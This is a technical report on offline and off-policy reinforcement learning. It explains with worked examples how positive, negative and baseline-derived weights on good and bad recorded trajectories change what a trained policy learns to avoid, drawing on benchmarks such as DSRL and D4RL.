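# How weighting good and bad trajectories changes what a trained policy learns to avoid

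## Training a policy from recordings marked good or bad

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a policy from scores on its behaviour. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Usually the policy acts, receives a score and changes a little. It can also learn without acting, from recordings of good and bad behaviour. Whoever runs the training then has to choose a weight for each recording, which is a number that sets how much it counts. A larger weight on a good recording makes the policy imitate it more closely. The effect of a weight on a bad recording is less obvious, because it depends on where the weight enters the training formula, on its sign, and on what else the policy could do instead.

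### Policies, trajectories and costs

A policy π takes action a in a situation, or state, s with probability π(a|s). A trajectory τ is one recorded run from start to finish: a state, the action taken there, the next state, and so on. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives each step t a reward r_t for progress on the task and a cost c_t for breaking a safety rule. Their sums over the run are the return R(τ) and the total cost C(τ). Safe reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest average return among those whose average total cost is at most a threshold κ. Because the two sums are kept separate, the designer doesn't have to decide in advance how many minutes saved are worth one collision.

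These terms also apply to a language model. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the trajectory is the full response. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Often the only score is for the finished response.

### Learning from a fixed stock of data

The case for training from recordings is strongest where mistakes do serious harm. A driving policy that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes in order to learn from them, and Liu and colleagues consider exploring unknown actions on real roads unfeasible. With language models, the motive is more often to save computing, since generating new responses takes a lot of it and old ones are already available.

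Whatever produced the recordings goes by the name of behaviour policy. It may be a human driver, an older model or a mixture of several programs, and the people doing the training often do not know what it was. The simplest thing to do with its output is to copy it. Behaviour cloning picks the policy that maximises

Σ log π(a_t | s_t),

summed over every recorded step. The logarithm turns the product of action probabilities along a trajectory into a sum, so raising this total makes the recorded trajectories as a whole more probable. No reward appears in the formula. If drivers in the data braked in seven out of ten recordings of some situation, a cloned policy that fits the data well will brake there with probability 0.7, whether or not braking was wise. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends cloning as the first baseline in any study of this kind, and also gives its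 main limit, which is that a clone cannot easily become better than the behaviour policy.

Many methods compare the policy in training with a frozen reference policy, π_ref, which is usually either cloned from the data or a copy of the model from before training. They measure the change with the log ratio log[π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)], which is zero where an action's probability is unchanged, positive where the action has become more likely, and negative where it has become less likely. Papers use the name inconsistently. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) uses "reference" for the distribution that generated the data, which this report calls the behaviour policy. The reference and behaviour policies can be the same, but need not be.

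Training is on-policy when the trajectories come fresh from the current policy, and off-policy when they come from a different policy or an earlier version of the same one. Policy gradient, the standard family of methods for language models, assumes fresh trajectories in its basic form. It raises or lowers the log-probability of the policy's latest actions according to how well they turned out. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, note that developers still routinely run it off-policy, because they reuse stored data, because generation and learning run on separate machines that get out of sync, or because regenerating everything after each update takes too much compute. Training on a fixed dataset is the extreme case of off-policy training.

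The difference between on-policy training and training on a fixed dataset has a practical consequence for bad behaviour, which Le Roux and colleagues mention in a footnote. In on-policy training, a policy that has nearly stopped doing something bad also generates almost no new examples of it, so the correction fades on its own. In a fixed dataset, the bad recording remains and keeps contributing to the updates.

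### Where the labels come from

Trajectories are labeled desirable if training should make them more likely and undesirable if it should make them less likely. In safety work, the label usually starts from a cost limit. In *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025) put every trajectory above the limit in the undesirable set. They then rank the safe ones by return, call the top share desirable, and add the bottom share to the undesirable set. A robot that moved slowly and hurt nobody can therefore get the same label as one that ran into a wall, even though only the second was unsafe.

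For language models, the label may come from a person's rating. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, a method for training on simple good-or-bad signals, suggest labelling ratings above some threshold good and those below it bad, and giving extreme ratings more weight. For a maths problem, a program can assign the label by comparing the final answer with the known one. Some datasets contain only comparisons, in which someone preferred one response to another. Ethayarajh and colleagues split these pairs, treating the preferred response as desirable and the other as undesirable. This assumption is naive, as they acknowledge, because the rejected response may be a decent answer that was compared with a better one.

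Labels don't have to cover the whole dataset. *OSIL* (2026), a method for learning safe behaviour by imitation, trains on a small set of trajectories marked as non-preferred (high return but high cost) and a much larger set of unmarked successful runs, some costly and some not.

All these labels apply to a whole trajectory, so a run labeled desirable can contain a bad action that happened to do no harm. Liu and colleagues describe how this happens in simulated navigation tasks with random starting positions, where some starting positions leave a clear path to the goal and the run earns a high return at zero cost by luck. Conversely, one bad action can get a run labeled undesirable even if it was sensible up to that point.

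### Where a weight can enter

Weighted cloning multiplies each trajectory's sum of log-probabilities by a weight. This weight can come from three sources.

Each trajectory can have its own weight. Gong and colleagues give each desirable trajectory a weight w that rises with its return, from 0.5 for the lowest return in the original dataset to 1 for the highest, so a trajectory halfway up the range gets 0.75. They give every unsafe trajectory a weight of 1 because they reason that a high return does not make it acceptable.

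A weight can apply to a whole class of trajectories, with λ_d multiplying the loss on all desirable trajectories and λ_u the loss on all undesirable ones. The two are usually set to different values because the classes are imbalanced. The same pair of values can have rather different effects depending on how the loss is averaged. For example, if a dataset has 200 desirable and 800 undesirable trajectories and λ_d = λ_u = 1, averaging over the whole dataset gives the undesirable class four times the total weight of the desirable one, while averaging within each class first gives them equal weight.

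Or the weight can come from the reward itself, less a baseline V:

A = r − V.

*Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) studies weighting each trajectory by its reward minus a baseline V. A trajectory with a reward below V gets a negative weight, so training lowers its probability without anyone having to label it undesirable. Suppose a checker awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With V = 0, correct answers have weight 1 and wrong ones have weight 0, so the wrong ones don't affect training. With V = 0.5, the weights are +0.5 and −0.5. With V = 0.9, they are +0.1 and −0.9, so nearly all the weight goes to making wrong answers less likely. V is often the average reward over several responses to the same prompt, as in the loss that *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) analyses. If two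 of eight responses are correct, V is 0.25, so each correct response gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25.

The three sources can be combined freely because they multiply into one weight per trajectory. A positive class weight λ_u acts as a negative weight when the objective subtracts the undesirable term.

### Three things that go by the name of avoidance

It is easy to write that a policy "learned to avoid" something and leave open which of several quite different things happened.

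A policy may avoid a bad behaviour only because it had no examples of it to copy. Removing the bad recordings and cloning the rest makes the behaviour rare in this way, and it can work well. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) reports that a policy cloned from only the truly safe trajectories kept within its cost budget on eight of nine tasks. But this training gives the policy no information against the bad behaviour, so if it reaches a state unlike any in the safe recordings, nothing it has learned rules out the bad action.

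Pushing the policy away from a bad recording means keeping the recording in the data with a negative weight, so that each training step lowers its probability. This gives the policy evidence against the behaviour but not a replacement for it. Probabilities must sum to one, so whatever probability the bad action loses goes to other actions, and the penalty alone does not specify which ones.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used method, trains on pairs of responses in which one is preferred and the other rejected. It rewards the policy for widening the gap between their probabilities, each measured against a reference policy. Le Roux and colleagues point out that this objective can improve even when the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. Suppose both responses start at probability 0.10, and training lowers the preferred one to 0.05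 and the rejected one to 0.01. The objective improves because the preferred response, which was as likely as the rejected one, is now five times as likely. But the total probability of all other responses has risen from 0.80 to 0.94, and the pair contains no judgement about any of them.

Evaluators can distinguish these cases by checking what the policy does instead of the bad behaviour, but not by counting only how often the bad behaviour appears.

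### The DSRL benchmark

Much of the evidence on weighting in safety tasks comes from Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning (DSRL), a public collection that Liu and colleagues released. It holds 38 datasets with just over 75,000 trajectories. The experiments in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) all run on DSRL tasks. Some studies also build their labels from the collection. For instance, *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses it to generate synthetic feedback in place of human judgements.

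The datasets come from three simulators.

| Simulator | Datasets | Task | What incurs cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium | 21 | Steer a point or car robot to an objective; make a robot body run or swim | Entering hazard regions; exceeding a speed limit |
| BulletSafetyGym | 8 | Move a ball, car, drone or ant forward or around a circle | Leaving the safe region; exceeding a speed limit in the forward tasks |
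| MetaDrive | 9 | Drive to a destination on easy, medium or hard roads in varying traffic | Collisions, leaving the road, speeding |

Liu and colleagues trained a range of existing safe-learning algorithms under looser and tighter cost limits to get a wide spread of behaviour. They then pooled the runs and threw out those that crowded together at the same reward and cost. For MetaDrive, they varied how aggressively a standard driver model behaved. The resulting datasets are probably more evenly spread than a company's driving logs would be. The benchmark includes filters that remove part of the data to imitate records from overly timid or reckless sources.

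Each trained policy gets two scores, both from plain sums over an episode. If the policy earns a return R_π and a total cost C_π, then

normalised reward = (R_π − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

normalised cost = (C_π + ε) / (κ + ε)

where r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest returns on record for the task, κ is the cost threshold, and ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero when κ = 0. For any other threshold ε is zero and the cost score is just C_π / κ. A normalised cost of at most 1 means that the policy kept the limit.

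Suppose returns on a SafetyGymnasium task range from 10 to 30, and a policy earns 22 with a total cost of 30. Its normalised reward is 12/20 = 0.6. With a threshold of 40, its normalised cost is 30/40 = 0.75, which is safe because it is below 1. The benchmark averages scores over three thresholds, which for SafetyGymnasium are 20, 40 and 80. The policy's normalised costs are then 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, so it passes with a mean of about 0.88 even though it exceeds the strictest limit by 50%.

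Averages over tasks can also hide failures on individual tasks. On BulletSafetyGym, Liu and colleagues found that cloning all the data gave a mean reward of 0.64 and a mean cost of 3.36, while cloning only the safe trajectories gave 0.52 and 0.82. The policy cloned from safe trajectories exceeded the cost limit on two of the eight tasks, even though it looks safe on average.

### A four-action example

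Many parts of a long training run affect a benchmark score, so a case small enough to work out by hand is useful. One such case has a single situation and 100 recordings, each containing one action. Half of the recordings are desirable and half are undesirable.

| Action | Character | In desirable recordings | In undesirable recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Safe and productive | 30 | 10 |
| B | Safe but slow | 15 | 15 |
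| C | Harmful | 5 | 25 |
| D | Unlogged | 0 | 0 |

Like real labels, these are imperfect. Five runs that included the harmful action still turned out well enough to be marked desirable, and ten that included the best action went wrong for some other reason. B is safe, but it appears equally often in desirable and undesirable runs, so the counts alone don't show whether to avoid it. The policy could also take action D, which never appears in the data. D might be harmless or worse than C, and the recordings provide no evidence either way.

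## Weights that are never negative

The mildest way to use the labels is weighted cloning in which no weight is below zero. Training maximises

Σ w_i log π(a_i | s_i),

summed over all recorded steps. *Offline Imitation Learning Through Graph Search and Retrieval* (2024) uses this one formula for plain cloning, where every weight is 1, and for several better-known methods that differ only in their rule for w. Throwing data away also fits the formula. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) describes filtering as the ordinary training loss with a weight of zero on any document whose average reward falls below a threshold.

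### What the weighted policy converges to

Suppose the policy can take any probabilities it likes in a state s. Write μ(a|s) for the behaviour policy's probability of action a there, and w̄(s,a) for the average weight of the recordings in which it took a. With enough data, the part of the objective that concerns s is proportional to

Σ_a μ(a|s) w̄(s,a) log π(a|s).

At the maximum, shifting probability from one action to another no longer helps, which means that the marginal gain μ(a|s) w̄(s,a) / π(a|s) is the same for every action the policy still uses. Hence

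π(a|s) = μ(a|s) w̄(s,a) / Σ_b μ(b|s) w̄(s,b).

An action that never appears in the data has μ = 0 and gets zero probability, however good or bad it might be. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change the policy, so λ_d = 2 with λ_u = 1 gives the same policy as λ_d = 1 with λ_u = 0.5. A bad action loses probability only if the data contains better-weighted actions in the same state. If a state has only one recorded action, that action gets probability 1 for any positive weight. For example, the policy fully copies a reckless manoeuvre with a weight of 0.01 if no other driver was recorded in that situation.

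Here is the formula applied to the four-action example, with the weight on desirable recordings held at 1.

| Weight on undesirable recordings | A (safe, productive) | B (safe, slow) | C (harmful) | D (unlogged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 30% | 23% | 0% |
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% |

In the middle row, C has 5 desirable recordings and 25 undesirable ones at half weight, which makes 17.5 out of 75. The last row ignores the undesirable recordings, and the policy still takes the harmful action C one time in ten, because five of the 50 desirable recordings contain it. No pair of non-negative class weights gets C below 10%. Trajectory weights could, if they happened to be low on those five recordings. If those five had a weight of 0.5 and the other desirable ones a weight of 1, C would fall to about 5%.

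B stays at 30% throughout because its average weight always equals the average over the whole dataset. In general, the change in how often a behaviour occurs equals the covariance between the behaviour and the weights, divided by the average weight. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which applies such weights to recorded runs of language-model agents, points out that a behaviour can therefore become more common without being rewarded, if it appears in runs that did well for other reasons. In robotics, *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tries to detect bad moments inside good stretches by scoring short chunks of action on how far progress dips along the way as well as on the difference between start and end.

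### Exponential weights

The class weights in the example are arbitrary, but an older line of work derives the weights from the returns. In reward-weighted regression, which Peters and Schaal introduced in 2007, the weight of an action is exp(R/α), where R is the return that followed it and α > 0 is the temperature. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) replaces the return with the advantage A = R − V(s), the amount by which the return exceeds the average return from state s, so the weight becomes exp(A/α).

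The exponential comes out of a constrained problem. Peng and colleagues look for the policy with the largest expected improvement over the behaviour policy, subject to a cap on how far it may move from that policy. They measure the distance by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The solution is

π*(a|s) = μ(a|s) exp(A(s,a)/α) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. Fitting a neural network to π* turns out to be weighted cloning with weights exp(A/α). This is the earlier formula again with a particular choice of w̄, so it has the same property that unrecorded actions get nothing.

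V(s) is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels within that state, and reward weighting and advantage weighting have the same optimum. The baseline still matters because one network serves all the states. Without it, steps from high-return states get most of the weight and the network fits the rest poorly. Peng and colleagues found that removing the baseline clearly hurt performance. On a simulated two-legged walker, reward-weighted regression reached a return of 406 and their method reached 5,813, but their method also reused older data, so the baseline doesn't account for the whole gap. These runs collected new data during training. On fixed datasets, the method matched or outperformed the policies that had produced the data.

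The temperature sets how sharply the weights separate good from bad. As α grows, every exponent approaches zero, all weights approach 1, and the method becomes plain cloning. As α shrinks, the best recording outweighs everything else. Suppose that desirable recordings in the four-action example have a return of 1 and undesirable ones 0. At α = 1 an undesirable recording counts 0.37 times as much as a desirable one, and C falls to about 21%. At α = 0.1 it counts less than a twenty-thousandth as much, and C sits at the same 10% that filtering gave. (Some papers multiply by α where others divide, so that a high α means sharp weights.)

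### Weighting whole trajectories, and the problem of luck

Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, give one weight to a complete run. They rescale returns so that the worst run in the dataset has 0 and the best has 1, and set

w_i = exp(G_i/α) / Σ_j exp(G_j/α),

where G_i is the rescaled return of trajectory i. This choice maximises the weighted average return plus α times the entropy of the weights, a measure of how evenly they spread. Without the entropy term, all the weight would go to the single best trajectory. They mostly used α = 0.1, at which the best run counts about 22,000 times as much as the worst and about 150 times as much as one halfway between.

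Weighting trajectories by return is a problem when returns reflect lucky starts as well as skill, as they do in the simulated navigation tasks. Suppose a clumsy robot starts next to its goal and gets a return of 0.9, while a skilled one starts far away and gets 0.6. At α = 0.1, the clumsy run has 20 times the weight of the skilled one. Hong and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the return expected from the starting state, which they estimate by regression over the dataset. If runs that start near the goal average 0.95 and distant ones average 0.4, the clumsy run's advantage is −0.05 and the skilled run's is +0.2, so the skilled run now has about 12 times the weight of the clumsy one.

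The correction deals with lucky starts but not with luck later in the run. Hong and colleagues give a case with two actions, one that always returns 0.6 and one that is a coin flip between 0 and 1. If only recordings with a return above 0.8 have weight, the policy always flips the coin. The weighted data has an average return of 1, but the policy's average return is 0.5, less than the 0.6 from the other action. Exponential weights hardly help. At α = 0.1, with both actions equally common, the coin flip has an average weight of about 11,000 and the other action about 400, so the policy flips about 96% of the time. Subtracting a baseline makes no difference, because both actions belong to the same state. For a driving policy, the coin flip might be a risky overtaking manoeuvre that usually saves time.

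Methods that weight single steps can have the same problem. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) estimates an action's advantage as the rise in value from one state to the next. It notes that this estimate is too optimistic in random environments because it credits the action with whatever happened next.

### Datasets with few good runs

To test their weights, Hong and colleagues mixed a small share of runs by a well-trained policy into runs of random actions, using four simulated robots from D4RL, a public benchmark. The table shows the results for cloning when the good runs came from an expert. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 1 matches the expert. Each cell gives the score for plain cloning, then the score for cloning with advantage weights.

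| Expert share of data | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.30 → 0.31 | 0.02 → 0.02 | 0.04 → 0.17 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| 5% | 0.31 → 1.01 | 0.02 → 0.14 | 0.04 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 1.03 |
| 10% | 0.34 → 1.19 | 0.02 → 0.68 | 0.05 → 1.03 | 0.03 → 1.08 |
| 50% | 0.44 → 1.24 | 0.80 → 0.92 | 0.04 → 1.10 | 0.01 → 1.08 |

Weighting took three of the four robots from near failure to roughly expert level when 5% of the data came from the expert, but it did almost nothing for three of the four when only 1% did. Plain cloning failed on Hopper and Walker2d even with half the data from the expert, probably because a walking robot falls over when it mixes in random actions.

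Cloning only the top 10% of runs did much worse than weighting in most of these mixtures. On Walker2d it scored 0.01 with 10% expert data and 0.25 with 50%. With 1% expert data, it did worse because nine tenths of the runs it kept were random ones. The best cut-off seems to depend on the dataset, which the person choosing the cut-off may not know well.

Weighted cloning beat plain cloning on 58 of the study's 62 datasets, which included 30 ordinary ones. The gains were largest where some returns were far above average. There was little to gain on datasets from a single policy, where the runs are much alike. On pure expert data for Hopper, for example, plain cloning scored 1.09 and cloning with advantage weights scored 1.08. Return weights and advantage weights did about equally well, likely because these robots always start in nearly the same position, so the experiment barely tested the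 correction for lucky starts.

Hong, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested this in a follow-up, *Beyond Uniform Sampling*. They built 32 datasets with varied starting states and run lengths, and found that advantage weighting had only limited success against lucky starts. The expected return from a starting state is hard to estimate from a limited number of finite runs. They got better results by learning a weight for each step, chosen to raise the average reward of the reweighted data while keeping that data consistent with how the environment moves from state to state.

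In *Trajectory-wise Iterative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Auto-bidding*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024) applied trajectory weighting to advertising auctions at Alibaba. Each trajectory is a day of bidding, and returns are so noisy that a high return is often weak evidence that the bids were good. They therefore compute the weights from estimated expected rewards instead of observed rewards.

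Weighting has also worked on physical robots. *TOPReward* (2026) weights the steps of 50 imperfect demonstrations per task by estimated progress. It reports better results than plain cloning on all six tasks, with ten trials per task.

### The cost of sharp weights

Concentrating the weight on a few trajectories leaves the policy with little to learn from. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is a common measure of how much data remains. It equals the number of trajectories when all weights are equal and 1 when a single trajectory has all the weight. With 1,000 runs that return 0, nine that return 0.7 and one that returns 1, the effective sample size at α = 0.1 is about 2, even though ten of the runs were good. Peng and colleagues cap the weights, mainly to stop a few huge ones from destabilising training. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2023), in *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations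 and Examples*, deliberately leave a small weight on the less useful parts of their data, which keeps the policy from moving too far from the recorded behaviour.

In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) saw severe overfitting when they used sharp advantage weights on a small maze dataset. They also compared advantage weighting with a method that pushes the policy directly towards actions with a high estimated value, while a cloning term keeps it near the data. The direct method did as well or better in 15 of 16 settings. On one simulated walker, it scored 191 and advantage weighting scored 99, using the same value estimates. They advise against using weighted cloning at all.

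That advice concerns reward, and the direct method's advantage is less clear for safety. It gains reward partly by trying actions somewhat beyond the recorded ones. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Generative Trajectory Policies* (2025) counts this as a drawback, because the value estimates for such actions rest on little or no data. Weighted cloning doesn't fully rule out new actions either. It gives unlogged actions zero probability only if the policy is flexible enough to match any distribution. A simpler policy that outputs one steering angle may average a recorded swerve to the left and a recorded swerve to the right, and drive straight into the obstacle. Park and colleagues say the outputs of weighted cloning always lie within the convex hull of the recorded actions, which contains those actions and all blends of them.

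### Nothing to keep away from

The other limit does not depend on the temperature. Suppose the four-action example had no lucky recordings of C, instead of five, so that C appeared only in undesirable runs. If those runs have a weight of 0, the policy gives C, which went wrong 25 times, the same probability of zero as D, which nobody has tried.

The result is harmless in this one state, but the policy, like any cloned only from good runs, hasn't learned to avoid C in unfamiliar states. A small positive weight on the failures doesn't help, because it still pushes the policy towards C, only less strongly. The 25 recordings count against C only if their weight is negative.

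## Weights that can be negative: from copying the data to leaving it

Suppose each undesirable recording in the four-action example has weight −k, where k is positive, while each desirable one keeps weight 1. Training still maximises the weighted sum of log-probabilities, but it can now raise that sum by making undesirable recordings less likely. The earlier formula for the final policy no longer works once an average weight is negative, because a probability cannot be negative. We then have to look at the training steps themselves to find out what happens.

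### The push on each action

A policy over a finite set of actions is usually a softmax policy. The network outputs a number z_a, called a logit, for each action a, and the action's probability is

π_a = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b).

Raising one logit makes that action more likely and all the others less likely. A recording with weight w adds w times the log-probability of its action to the objective. The derivative of that log-probability with respect to z_a is 1 − π_a if a is the recorded action, and −π_a if it is not. A recording with a positive weight therefore raises the logit of its own action and lowers every other logit in proportion to that action's current probability. A negative weight reverses both effects.

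Let c_a be the net weight of action a, meaning the sum of the weights of all its recordings. Let p be the total positive weight in the data and q the total negative weight, counted as a positive number. The net weights then add up to p − q, and the total push on the logit of action a is

c_a − (p − q) π_a.

The net weight c_a comes from the action's own recordings. The rest is a side effect of the whole dataset, and its sign depends only on whether the total positive weight or the total negative weight is larger.

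An unlogged action has c_a = 0, so only the side effect changes its logit, even though the data contains no evidence about the action. When p is larger than q, training pushes the logit down, and the push weakens as the action becomes rarer. When q is larger than p, training pushes the logit up, and the push strengthens as the action becomes more common.

Training converges where every push is zero, which gives π_a = c_a / (p − q). This is the weighted-cloning formula with net weights. It holds as long as p exceeds q and no net weight is negative.

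### The four-action example with a penalty

In the example, the net weights are 30 − 10k for A, 15 − 15k for B, 5 − 25k for C and 0 for D, with p = 50 and q = 50k. The table shows the policy that training approaches if run long enough. An even start means all four actions begin at 25%.

| Penalty k | Net weights of A, B, C, D | Final policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30, 15, 5, 0 | A 60%, B 30%, C 10% |
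| 0.1 | 29, 13.5, 2.5, 0 | A 64%, B 30%, C 6% |
| 0.2 | 28, 12, 0, 0 | A 70%, B 30% |
| 0.5 | 25, 7.5, −7.5, 0 | A 85%, B 15% |
| 0.7 | 23, 4.5, −12.5, 0 | A 100% |
| 2 | 10, −15, −45, 0 | A 100% (from an even start) |
| 4 | −10, −45, −95, 0 | D 100% (from an even start) |

A small penalty can get the harmful action C below 10%, which no pair of non-negative class weights could do. At k = 0.2, the 25 bad recordings of C exactly cancel the five lucky ones. The probability of C then falls toward zero, but slowly, because only the side effect is still lowering it, and that effect weakens as C becomes rare.

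Above k = 0.2, the push on C no longer fades as C becomes rare. At k = 0.5 it stays at about −7.5, so C's probability shrinks exponentially and its logit falls without limit. The pushes on the four logits always sum to zero, so if C's logit keeps falling, others must keep rising. A and B can hold a steady ratio only if their logits rise at the same speed, which at k = 0.5 happens with A at 85% and B at 15%. By about k = 0.64, B, the safe but slow action, has also vanished, although its net weight is still positive.

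B's net weight turns negative above k = 1, and A's above k = 3. At k = 4, if all four start equally likely, the first pushes are +27.5 on A, −7.5 on B, −57.5 on C and +37.5 on D. A gains at first, but D gains more, and the side effect now favours whatever is already common, so D ends up with all the probability. The policy has learned to avoid everything in the data and always choose D, which was never recorded.

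When q exceeds p, the starting point matters too. Suppose the policy starts as a clone of all the data, with A at 40%, B and C at 30% each, and D at almost nothing. At k = 4, the first pushes on A, B and C are +50, 0 and −50, and the policy ends up on A. A clone's first step has this direction for any k, because the clone behaves like the data, which makes the step effectively on-policy. Arnal and colleagues point out that the baseline doesn't change the average direction of an on-policy update. Training only on a model's own fresh errors therefore has the same average direction as training only on its fresh successes.

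Now suppose the policy starts with half its probability on D and the other half split in the same proportions as the data. At k = 2, D's first push is +25 and A's is +20, and the policy ends up on D even though A still has a positive net weight. A heavy penalty is therefore most dangerous for a policy that already gives a lot of probability to a particular unlogged action.

### Three regimes

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, prove a general version of this result. It covers softmax policies and also Gaussian policies, which output an average action, such as a steering angle, with a fixed amount of random variation around it. The result depends on the negative-to-positive ratio ρ = q/p. Let m₊ be the average of the positively weighted actions and m₋ the average of the negatively weighted ones, each computed with its weights. (For a softmax policy, these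 averages are lists of probabilities.) If ρ is below 1, the policy settles at

m₊ + ρ/(1 − ρ) · (m₊ − m₋),

provided that this is something the policy can represent. The policy starts from the target that the good recordings alone would give it and moves past that target, directly away from the bad recordings.

In the four-action example, ρ equals k. The good recordings average 60% A, 30% B and 10% C, and the bad ones average 20%, 30% and 50%, so the difference is +40 points for A, 0 for B and −40 for C. At ρ = 0.2, the factor ρ/(1 − ρ) is 0.25, which moves ten points from C to A. At ρ = 0.5, the factor is 1, and the formula gives 100% for A, 30% for B and −30% for C. No policy can assign a negative probability, so C's logit never converges.

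A steering angle has no boundary to limit how far the policy moves. Suppose the good recordings steer 2° to the right on average and the bad ones 1° to the left. The policy settles at 2.75° right when ρ = 0.2, 5° when ρ = 0.5, and 29° when ρ = 0.9. At ρ = 0.99, the formula gives 299°. The recordings are the same in every case, but for the larger values of ρ the policy may be far from anything a driver did.

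Training climbs the objective, whose shape depends on ρ. When ρ is below 1, p exceeds q and the objective is a hill, so training stops at the top if the hill has one. At ρ = 1, p equals q and the objective is an endless slope, along which the policy drifts at a constant rate unless the good and bad averages coincide. Above 1, q exceeds p and the objective is a bowl. Its only flat point, if it has one, is the bottom, and the slightest disturbance makes the policy climb away from it, so there is no stable resting point at a finite distance. A Gaussian policy then escapes exponentially fast, because the push from a recording grows with the distance to it. A smaller learning rate slows the escape but cannot prevent it.

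Since ρ compares totals, it depends on how many recordings of each kind there are. With 200 desirable and 800 undesirable recordings, a weight of only −0.25 on each undesirable one brings ρ to 1.

### When moving past the good examples helps

The new position may be better or worse. In the steering example, 2.75° might be safer than 2° or might put the car in a ditch. To find out when the extra movement helps, Huo and colleagues varied ρ in an artificial task and held everything else fixed. The policy received a description of a situation and chose a point in a plane, and its reward depended on how close the point was to a hidden optimum. Each situation had four good recordings and eight bad ones. The optimum was 0.70 units from the centre of the good recordings, and one of the bad recordings was 0.50 units from that centre on the opposite side. Pushing away from that recording therefore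 moved the policy straight towards the optimum. The other bad recordings were just as bad but lay in different directions, most of them further from the policy.

As ρ rose from zero, the reward in situations not used for training climbed above what the good recordings alone could achieve. As ρ rose further, the policy kept moving but the reward fell, collapsing at the largest values. The formula helps explain why. If the well-placed bad recording were the only bad one, the policy's average action would land on the optimum at ρ = 0.58. At ρ = 0.8 it would overshoot by 1.3 units, and the reward would drop to 0.22, compared with 0.65 at the centre of the good recordings.

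The task shows that a policy trained with negative weights can do better than any good recording. But the task's optimum lies, by design, in the direction away from the failures. In a real dataset, nobody knows whether moving in that direction leads to better behaviour, so the best ρ has to be found by testing, and it may be zero.

### Setting the balance with a baseline

To remedy this, Huo and colleagues, like Le Roux and colleagues, shrink the negative weight on actions that the policy has already become unlikely to take. Arnal and colleagues adjust the balance between positive and negative weights across the whole dataset with a single number, the baseline V in the weight r − V. They call the method Asymmetric REINFORCE, after the basic policy-gradient algorithm.

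With rewards of 0 and 1 and a success rate of s, the positive weight per trajectory is s(1 − V) on average and the negative weight is (1 − s)V. The difference is

p − q = s(1 − V) − (1 − s)V = s − V.

The two sides balance (ρ = 1) exactly when the baseline equals the success rate. For other rewards, p − q is the average reward in the data minus V.

The four-action example fits this description, since weights of 1 and −k are in the same proportion as 1 − V and −V when V = k/(1 + k). C, B and A get a net weight of zero at penalties of 0.2, 1 and 3, which correspond to baselines of 1/6, 1/2 and 3/4. These baselines equal the actions' success rates in the data (5 of 30 for C, 15 of 30 for B and 30 of 40 for A). An action's net weight turns negative when the baseline rises above its success rate, so a baseline higher than the success rate of every recorded action gives all of them negative net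 weights.

The usual baseline for language models, the average reward over a group of responses, puts training exactly on the boundary, where the positive and negative weights have equal totals. In the earlier case of two correct responses out of eight, both totals are 1.5. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives the general case for a group of B responses, a fraction s of them correct, with the baseline shifted up by δ. The positive total is Bs(1 − s − δ) and the negative total is B(1 − s)(s + δ), so any downward shift makes the positive total larger than the negative one. Being on the boundary does no harm in on-policy training, but it leaves no margin when the data is old.

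Even when the positive and negative weights have equal totals, good and bad responses may not affect the loss equally. Each response contributes its weight times its log-probability under the current policy, and *ASymPO* (2026) points out that these log-probabilities can diverge between good and bad responses when generation and training run asynchronously. If the negative log-probability per token is three times as large for wrong responses as for correct ones, the wrong responses contribute three times as much to the loss in magnitude, although the weights still sum to zero.

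### What a baseline below the average guarantees

Arnal and colleagues prove that if the baseline V is below the average reward in the data, training a softmax policy to convergence never gives a lower average reward than the behaviour policy's. The proof is short when V is also below every reward. No weight is then negative, and the final policy takes each action in proportion to its frequency in the data times r − V. Its average reward exceeds the behaviour policy's by the variance of the rewards divided by the gap between the average reward and V. A very low baseline is therefore safe but improves the policy only slightly.

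The policy is guaranteed to improve, but it may not learn the best action. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* gives an example with three actions that earn 0, 0.8 and 1. The behaviour policy takes them with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, for an average reward of 0.58. With V = 0.58, the net weights are −0.174, 0.132 and 0.042. On the boundary, the action with the largest net weight gets all the probability, so the policy converges to the second action. The third earns more but was too rare in the data to have the largest weight.

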